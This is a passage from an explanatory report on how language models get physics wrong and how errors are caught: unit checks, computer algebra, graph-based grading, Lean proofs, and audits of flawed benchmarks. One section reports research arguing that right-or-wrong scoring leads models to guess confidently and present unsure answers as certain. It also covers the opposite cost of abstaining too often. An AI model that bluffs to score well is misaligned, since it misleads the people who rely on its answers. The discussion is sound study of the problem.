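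Asking other models to check the work helped, but in a few places Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms. One person's account of one project cannot show how common such errors are, but it shows that a model can make them in a field whose literature it has learned well.

### Dimensions, limits and conservation laws

The easiest check is whether both sides of an equation have the same units. The formula T = 2π√(g/L) cannot give the period of a pendulum, because its right side has units of one over time. This check cannot detect a missing 2π, since a pure number has no units.

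Programs can reliably check units and calculations. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a checker that uses Pint, a units library, to confirm that the units in each step agree, and reruns each supported operation to confirm the numbers. The checker leaves the meaning of a step to a neural network and does not guarantee that the science is correct. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes an astrophysics system, calls dimensional consistency "a necessary but weak check" for the same reason.

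Error (b) shows how weak it can be. The muon explanation implies that, at equal energy and radius,

P(electron) / P(muon) = (m_muon / m_electron)² ≈ 43,000.

The units cancel on both sides whatever the exponent is, because a ratio of two masses is a pure number. Dimensional analysis therefore cannot determine the exponent.

Substitution can. On a circle of radius R, the sideways force on a particle near the speed of light is F = γmc²/R, which is simply E/R. Putting this and γ = E/mc² into the first section's formula, P = q²γ²F² / (6πε₀m²c³), gives

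P = q²E⁴ / (6πε₀m⁴c⁷R²).

The mass now appears to the fourth power, which gives the correct ratio of 1.8 billion. If the explanation had included this last formula with m² in place of m⁴, a dimensional check would have caught the error, because the result would have had units of watts times kilograms squared. The explanation gave only a ratio, which has no units, so a dimensional check could not detect the error.

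A limiting case is a situation simple enough that the answer is already known. If gravity becomes very weak, a pendulum's period should become very long, and the correct formula gives this result. Such a test can expose an error that preserves the units, but only if the limit is well chosen. In the muon example, the obvious limit is to make the two masses equal. The ratio should then be 1, but it is 1 for every exponent, so the test can't detect a wrong exponent. In the superconductivity problem, checking t = 0 would have settled the question.

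Conservation laws rule out whole classes of claims. For example, a muon cannot decay into an electron and a single neutrino, because all three particles have spin ½ and the total angular momentum of two such particles is a whole number, which cannot match the muon's. But energy conservation does not determine how fast a muon radiates, so it would not expose error (b) either.

Another useful test is whether a number has a plausible size. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a real error much like the muon one. A paper had plotted the square of a coupling, a pure number that measures the strength of an interaction. The language model and the conversion program could both take the square root, or both could omit it. Either mistake produced an error of about eight orders of magnitude. The developers now let only the program convert values, and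 it first checks that they are plausible for the stated quantity.

Specialists can build stronger tests from the rules of their own field. *DualityCert* (2026) tests proposals that two different quantum field theories describe the same physics at low energies. If they do, certain quantities must match, and a program can compute them for both theories. A mismatch refutes the proposal. A proposal that passes receives a certificate of consistency, which is weaker than a proof. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test in condensed matter physics, recommends that developers build checks on units, conservation laws and limits into how models generate answers.

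### Computer algebra

A computer algebra program manipulates formulas exactly, so it can redo a model's integrals and derivatives. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) tested this on TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems graded from level 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, tried each problem 50 times. A checking program based on the same model then split each distinct solution into about eight steps. For 83% of the steps, it wrote a script in SymPy, a computer algebra program, and compared the result with the solution's.

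The table shows the percentage of problems solved by different ways of choosing one answer from the 50. The first row is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and the last is how often at least one attempt was right.

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 63.3 | 29.3 |
| Model grades its own solutions | 71.4 | 27.3 |
| Most common answer | 78.6 | 36.4 |
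| Step-by-step check with SymPy | 71.4 | 54.5 |
| Any correct attempt | 85.7 | 63.6 |

On the hardest problems, the algebra check chose a correct answer six times out of eleven, while the most common answer was correct four times. At level 4, the check did slightly worse than the most common answer. With so few problems, a difference of one or two could be chance. Part of the gain came from having the model reread each step rather than from SymPy.

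In one cosmology problem, the check found that an integral was wrong by a factor of σ, the width of a distribution. This error made the final result wrong. The check could test ordinary algebra, differentiation and integration, but approximations and limits only in part. It could not test general tensor calculations in relativity or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory. It sometimes marked down correct steps because it could not verify them.

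Checks can also be selective. The program in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026) changes an answer only when the question involves a relation that the program covers well. It intervened on 43 of 274 physics questions, correcting 26 or 27 errors, depending on how the model was trained, and introducing two. Accuracy rose by about nine percentage points.

Splitting problems into parts and checking each part may not help a strong model on easier problems. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports that a model solved all 20 problems in a small mathematics test in each of three runs, while a system that split the problems and checked each part with SymPy solved 16, 15 and 13. The splitting introduced errors that the checks did not repair. One check that did prove useful was comparing the answer with the full set of solutions, which could catch overlooked cases. If a model solves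 x² = 4 and gives only x = 2, putting 2 back into the equation reveals no error, but comparing the answer with the full set shows that −2 is missing.

### Grading a derivation as a graph

Most of these checks test steps one at a time. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also records how the steps depend on each other. It turns each reference solution into a graph of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those derived from it. A program then extracts the formulas from a model's answer and looks for matches in the graph.

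Two formulas can look different but be equivalent. To compare them without using a language model as the judge, the program gives random values to all the variables except one, solves both equations for the last variable and checks that the solutions agree. It repeats this several times.

A matched formula also earns credit for every formula that it depends on. The score is

score = (matched formulas and all their prerequisites) / (all formulas in the reference solution).

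The corrected muon calculation could be scored on five formulas: the radiation formula, γ = E/mc², F = E/R, the power with m⁴, and the ratio of 1.8 billion. The first three lead to the fourth, which leads to the fifth. An answer that contains the first two and then squares the mass ratio would score 2/5. One that reaches the fourth but makes an arithmetic error in the ratio would score 4/5, even if it omits the first three.

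GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 54% on steps and 29% on final answers. Zhao and colleagues classified the first wrong step in each solution. The main types of error were wrong conditions or assumptions, mistakes in derivation or calculation, and a wrong model of the physical situation. This supports the view that models often have trouble applying what they know.

The scores agreed only modestly with those of human experts on 70 solutions. The rank correlation was 0.35 (identical rankings would give 1), compared with 0.29 for a model judge and 0.21 for an earlier step-based method. The matching program can also fail. Ansari and colleagues found that PRISM-Physics rejected 48 correct final answers in a sample of 100 questions.

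The scoring rule is a limited way to find hallucinations. It gives no marks for a false formula that matches nothing in the graph, but it does not deduct any either. An answer that gives only the correct final formula receives full marks because the rule counts all the earlier formulas as derived, so a lucky guess would score as well as a complete derivation. The method also needs a reference solution, so it can grade a test but cannot check a new explanation that a user receives.

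### Formal proofs

Formal proof is the strictest check. A person or a model writes definitions, assumptions and conclusions in a language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each conclusion follows. If the program accepts the proof, it does not matter whether a human or an unreliable model wrote it.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives the example of a moving particle whose kinetic energy cannot be negative. Lean requires the mass to be specified as positive and will not create a particle without a proof of this. Anyone who uses a theorem must also prove that its conditions hold. A theorem about where the fragments of a projectile land on average could require that they land at the same time, and Lean would reject any use of it without a proof that they do. Formal proof could therefore prevent some of the scope errors that simpler checks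 miss.

The main obstacle is the limited coverage of formal physics libraries. Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, contained about 289,000 theorems in September 2026. Physlib, a shared library for physics, is much smaller, though it includes parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory and quantum information. AI has made formalization much faster. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, current models are very good at proving statements but less reliable at choosing definitions.

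Formal checking has found an error that physicists had missed for twenty years. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a widely cited 2006 result to Physlib. The result concerns the two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. The two Higgs doublet model makes sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit, and the 2006 paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee this. Tooby-Smith found a potential that meets the condition but has no lower limit, and confirmed this counterexample in Lean.

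The error affects only borderline cases, so it probably changes few later results, but it matters for retrieval. A search would have returned the 2006 theorem as a standard result, and a model that repeated it would have been wrong even though its answer was grounded in a source. Researchers have also formally checked newer work, as in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025).

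Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. *AxQM* (2026) gives an example from an existing set of test problems. The statement has the form "for every m there is a K such that f(m) ≤ K/m". A physicist would expect one K to work for every m, so that f has to shrink as m grows. But as written, K can be different for each m, and the statement is true of any function f because one can always choose K = m × f(m). Another problem is supposed to concern a particular quantum circuit, but the circuit does not appear in its formal statement.

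### Wrong starting formulas

Supporters of retrieval have a strong objection to all these methods, which test only what follows from a premise and can therefore miss a false one. If a model starts from the false premise that radiated power is proportional to E⁴/m² at a fixed radius, it can correctly derive a ratio of 43,000. Computer algebra would confirm the calculation, and Lean would accept a proof that the ratio follows from the premise. To find the error, someone has to compare the premise with a textbook or derive it from more basic laws, which also need a source.

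*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that take about 25 milliseconds each and run while a model is still reasoning. By the paper's own account, these checks cannot show whether a solution answers the intended problem, uses a sound strategy or "starts from valid premises". These limits closely match the failure patterns that Ansari and colleagues describe. The wrong formula in Schwartz's project is a similar case, since a correct derivation from it would still have given wrong results.

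Figures from medical physics suggest how much such checks can miss. *MedPhysBench* (2026) planted 150 errors in calculations. Only 34 were arithmetic slips, so repeating the arithmetic would have caught 23% of the errors. Another 14 were unit errors, and the remaining 102 were wrong formulas, wrong quantities or missing factors. Checking units would still not catch missing factors that were pure numbers, such as the 1.443 that converts a half-life into a mean life.

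Because language models have learned the formulas, they can catch many of these errors, but not all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 3 of the 58 wrong formulas and 11 of the 44 missing factors. A reference table of the required factors would give a checker something definite to compare against.

Some systems already combine dimensional checks with retrieval. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a language model assigns dimensions to each quantity in a dataset. The system then retrieves reference records for that quantity and compares the exponents of each base unit, so the check does not depend only on the model's memory.

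Even with outside facts, someone must still judge whether they apply. *ASTRA* ranks comparison with an established result above a dimensional check, but notes that the comparison assumes the result applies to the data. For the exploding projectile, a reference book would confirm the center-of-mass theorem, but someone would still have to consider when the pieces land to apply it correctly.

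## The view that training rewards guessing

Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives no points for blank answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so students who are unsure score better on average by guessing. On this view, models guess because developers tune them to tests scored this way, and the remedy is to change the scoring.

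In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### How text prediction produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues start with a model that has only learned to predict text. They argue that writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only true statements must already give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to sort true from false. If the probabilities do not separate the two on some subject, the model will write false statements about it.

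To make this precise, suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible false ones. The model's probabilities serve as a judge that labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. Half of the statements to be judged come from error-free text, and the other half are false ones chosen at random. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements labeled valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

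Both kinds of misjudgment lead the model to write false statements. A false statement labeled valid has a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes write it. A true statement labeled invalid has too little probability, and in a calibrated model the missing probability goes mostly to false statements. The factor of 2 comes from the fact that each kind of mistake can affect only half of the statements judged.

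Suppose a detector recorded an unusual event in one of 1,000 runs, and the training text doesn't include which one. One statement of the form "the event came from run n" is true and 999 are false. A model with no information about the run gives each statement a probability of 1/1,000, which is below 1/999, so the judge labels them all invalid. It is right about the false statements and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the statements judged. The misjudgment rate is therefore ½, δ is zero, and the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/999, or about 99.9%. This is consistent with picking a run at random, which would be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

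The bound for facts that appear only once in training, described two sections ago, is a special case of this result. The general result also covers patterns that a model could learn but represents badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it works with tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one D. The false power law in the muon example is closer to this kind of error than to a wrong guess about an unknown birthday.

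### Why later training does not remove them

After a model has learned to predict text, developers could teach it to avoid these errors by abstaining. Under right-or-wrong scoring, however, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Some of the tests use language models to grade answers, and these models occasionally mark a wrong but convincing answer as correct.

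OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses results from two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
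| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

These figures show that the incentive exists, but not how much guessing it causes. OpenAI says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect comes through developers, who use test scores when choosing training data, methods and models. The 2025 paper supports this step with an argument, not an experiment. A direct test would be to train the same model under both kinds of scoring and compare the results.

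### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, an answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

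*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow, in which wrong answers earn nothing and abstaining earns t points.

| Response | Usual scoring | Errors cost 3 points | Abstaining earns 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
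| Answer at 75% confidence | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answer at 90% confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. When the rule is stated, one model can do well at every confidence threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that often abstains does well at one threshold and a model that rarely abstains does well at another.

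Proponents of this view also want these rules in the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test does little if the other scores still reward guessing. In one experiment, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers from all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

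### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. The prompt tells the model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A model judge marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

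One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The accepted answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, and 28.0 counts as incorrect. If the model says it would need to check a table, its reply counts as not attempted.

The test's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. It excludes correct answers, including lucky guesses, so it is not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

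This is why a very knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. It should answer them all, even with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer. It will get about 5 wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 100% because it did not abstain on any of the questions it missed. A model that knows nothing and always abstains has a rate of 0%.

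In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' earlier listing, *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, from the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

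The October results also include a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Readers can use it to calculate how often two leading models were wrong. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect, share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
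| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (an error costs 1 point) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini, but also between four and five times as many wrong ones. It scores higher than Gemini if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is larger. The last row assumes that the models would answer the same questions under the harsher penalty, though they might have abstained more if the prompt had stated it.

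The test has a science, engineering and mathematics section but no separate hallucination rate for physics. When the test launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 had the best net score in the science section, while Claude 4.1 Opus was best overall. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and sixteenth overall, so a general ranking is a poor guide to a model's reliability in one field. Artificial Analysis shows the newer science results relative to other models, so readers can see how models rank but not their error rates.

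A model can do well on physics problems and still hallucinate often. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra has a high hallucination rate but came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the hard part of CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics reasoning.

### Training models to abstain

Developers could also use a penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing here as it does in tests, and the same penalty would discourage it.

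A second approach rewards accurate statements of confidence. A standard rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, stating 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Stating 60% gives the lowest average penalty, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Scoring requires a known correct answer, so the rule suits training on questions that have one better than training on open-ended explanations.

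Recent results suggest that developers can reduce guessing considerably. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The newer model was also modestly more accurate. But the models may differ in many ways, so outside measurements cannot show whether new training rewards caused the drop. The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable with these figures because the October version of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

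### Useful answers lost

The main drawback of abstention is that a model may withhold correct answers. With t = 0.75, a model should decline a question it has a 70% chance of getting right, although a physicist who could check the answer in a minute might want to see it. A guess at a new material's formula can also be worth testing even if it is probably wrong, as the discovery work in the section on missing knowledge suggested.

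A scoring rule can even favor a useless model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. The threshold for answering would also fall, to a one-in-three chance of being right.

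OpenAI notes that a small model may more easily identify questions it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with a little has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The same problem arises in physics when a model has been trained on a few papers on a subject and can produce a plausible answer.

### Misplaced confidence

Penalties for wrong answers work only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, and it earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 3 for a wrong one. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, so it will answer, but it will actually lose an average of 0.6.

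Better scoring can discourage a model from guessing between two uncertain answers, but it cannot make the model abstain when it misapplies knowledge and wrongly treats the answer as certain. In the exploding-projectile problem, GPT-5.6-Sol made the same unjustified center-of-mass argument in all four attempts. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used would probably have accepted the answer, because a second attempt would have agreed with the first.

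More abstention also changes the kind of errors that remain. Kim and colleagues note that as models express doubt more often, their remaining errors are mostly confident ones. Even if there are fewer errors, readers have less warning of each one.

### Doubt about single claims

Most of this work concerns questions with one short answer, but a physics explanation contains many claims. Kalai and colleagues count a response with any false statements as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

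Scoring a whole explanation as one answer can make a model abstain far too often. Suppose an explanation contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so with t = 0.75 the model should abstain, even though each claim is well above the threshold. If the same penalty applies to each claim separately, each has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, and the model should state them all.

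A useful explanation would therefore show which of its claims are uncertain. In the muon example, a model could state the muon's lifetime plainly, express uncertainty about whether other background sources matter, and leave out the reference if it cannot recall a real one. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know". They warn that attaching a probability to every statement can sound unnatural.

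In a derivation, doubt about a formula has to carry forward to any result that depends on it. If a model is only 70% sure of a formula, and a result is true only if the formula is, the model cannot be more than 70% sure of the result, however carefully it does the algebra. A reader who sees a warning beside the formula but none beside the final number could easily trust the number too much.

Hedges help only if hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones, so hedging every sentence would be no better than hedging none. Researchers can test whether a model's hedges are informative by checking both kinds of claims against known answers.

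## How often current models get physics wrong

Comparing a model's claims with known answers works only if those answers are right and the grader recognizes a correct reply. Physics tests often fail on both counts. In 2026, Ansari and colleagues had physicists re-examine six widely used tests. In most of the cases they reviewed, the model's physics was sound and the error was in the test or its grading.

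GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on a corrected version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, compared with 32.3% on the original. Low scores on such tests had suggested that leading models still struggle with advanced physics.

### How the audit worked

All six tests require a definite final answer, and the audit used only questions without pictures. Three tests draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench includes problems up to Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has the graph-based step scoring described two sections ago, though the audit used only its final answers. Specialists wrote new questions for CritPt, for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and for HLE-Physics, the physics part of the graduate-level test Humanity's Last Exam.

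Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields and sorted each apparent mistake into one of three categories:

- a model error, where the question and its reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong;
- a grader error, where the model's answer is right but the grading program or model judge rejected it;
- a benchmark error, where the question or its reference answer is defective.

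The researchers first ran GPT-5.6-Sol on four of the tests to find questions it missed. It had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Of 502 questions, the original graders accepted an answer to 252 and rejected every attempt at the other 250, which the reviewers then examined.

| Test | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
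|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The reviewers read every question they had selected from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, regardless of the model's answer. They found 21 flawed questions and five model errors among 56 CritPt questions, and 30 flawed questions and two model errors among 50 CMT-Benchmark questions.

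### A rejected answer and a flawed question

Most grader errors came from programs that compare formulas by fixed rules. One PHYBench question describes three identical balls on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives

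P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18,

so the two are equal, at about 0.136P. The grading program, which measures how much two expressions differ in form, gave the answer zero.

The benchmark errors include questions with more than one right answer. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes magnetic atoms that each interact with three neighbors. It sets the strength of every interaction to 1 but does not give the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with the Pauli matrices σ, and others with the spin operators S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of these operators, so the second convention gives ½ × ½ = ¼ of the energy. Two correct answers could therefore differ by a factor of four. The reviewers fixed the question by adding the formula.

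Other reference answers were wrong. A relativity question in HLE-Physics asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair of stars to the same expression for another pair. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2.

A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or timing. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the grader marked this correct abstention as an error. A test with such questions rewards guessing, even if unintentionally.

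### Scores before and after correction

The researchers dropped the flawed questions from four of the six tests. On the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they repaired flawed questions where possible and dropped three. They then retested the models, grading all six tests by the same method. The table shows average accuracy in percent over four attempts at each question, before and after correction.

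| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
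| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tools on the three tests with newly written questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, which may explain part of the gap between it and the other two models on those tests. No model had tools on the other three tests.

Some of the increases also depend on which questions were kept. Before correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics was equivalent to about 96 right answers out of 202. If all 96 were among the 116 questions kept, the score would be about 82% without any new right answers, so dropping questions could account for the whole rise to 78.7%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved a dropped question correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so they were not simply removing its failures.

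They did not look for flaws in the 252 questions on which the graders had accepted an answer, and some of these are probably flawed too. On CMT-Benchmark, 30 of the 50 questions were flawed, yet GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61%, so at least a fifth of all its attempts must have earned credit on flawed questions. A model can match a wrong reference answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

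CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers used the same grading method both times and kept all but one question. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 percentage points.

The comparison on CritPt is rougher. The earlier scores came from Artificial Analysis, which used all 70 questions and five attempts. The official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own. Graded against these, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 questions before any were repaired, so flawed wording explains little of the gap. A separate correction by Anthropic supports the higher figures. Its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after experts repaired 31 of the questions.

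### Reading the figure of 12 in 250

Reviewers examined 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong on every attempt, and 12 of them (4.8%) were real model errors. This is not the model's overall error rate in physics, because the 250 questions exclude any that it answered correctly at least once.

GPT-5.6-Sol attempted each of the 116 questions on the corrected HLE-Physics test four times, and 99 of its 464 attempts (21%) were wrong. Forty of those were on ten questions that it missed every time. The other 59 were on questions that it also answered correctly at least once, so someone who asks such a question only once cannot tell whether the answer they got is right. On the other five corrected tests, between 5% and 13% of the model's attempts were wrong.

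The count of 12 also depends on difficult judgments. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56. In 22 of these disagreements, one reviewer called the case a model error. A third review settled every disagreement, but counting all 22 as model errors would raise the total to at most 34. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them.

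Smaller models make many more mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model tested without tools, scored 38.8% on the corrected HLE-Physics and 28.2% on the corrected CritPt.

### Unpublished research calculations

Many test questions and their answers are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The problems come from eleven areas of theoretical physics, including fluid flow, particle physics and gravity, and most extend a known result by known methods. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighboring field considerably longer.

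The researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas, which avoids mistakes like the rope tension one. Each model worked alone, with no hints, and could write and run programs. It attempted each problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Right with web search, out of 50 | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
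| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems, for less than $3 each on average. The one it missed, which no model solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Astra seemed at first to have missed several others, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra's answers were right.

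With only 50 problems and one run, 49 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had used AI while solving their problems, so a few of the answers could have leaked.

Web search made little difference to most scores, although many problems need detailed formulas from specialized papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Missing knowledge can therefore explain only some of the models' errors in well-studied areas of theory. This may not apply to rare measured values, which the problems do not ask for.

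Retrieving a paper could also cause errors. One problem requires adapting a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a relevant paper although the problem specified different ones. It did not make this mistake without web search.

### Other recent results

Scores are also high on *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems. GPT-6 Astra now scores 90.4%, GPT-5.6-Sol 89.9% and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B 88.5%. Qwen did far worse than GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE-Physics, so the near-tie here suggests that these problems no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may also be due to errors in the test itself.

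Low scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5's 29% on final answers in PRISM-Physics, given two sections ago, came from a grading program that later turned out to reject many correct answers, and the model is several generations old.

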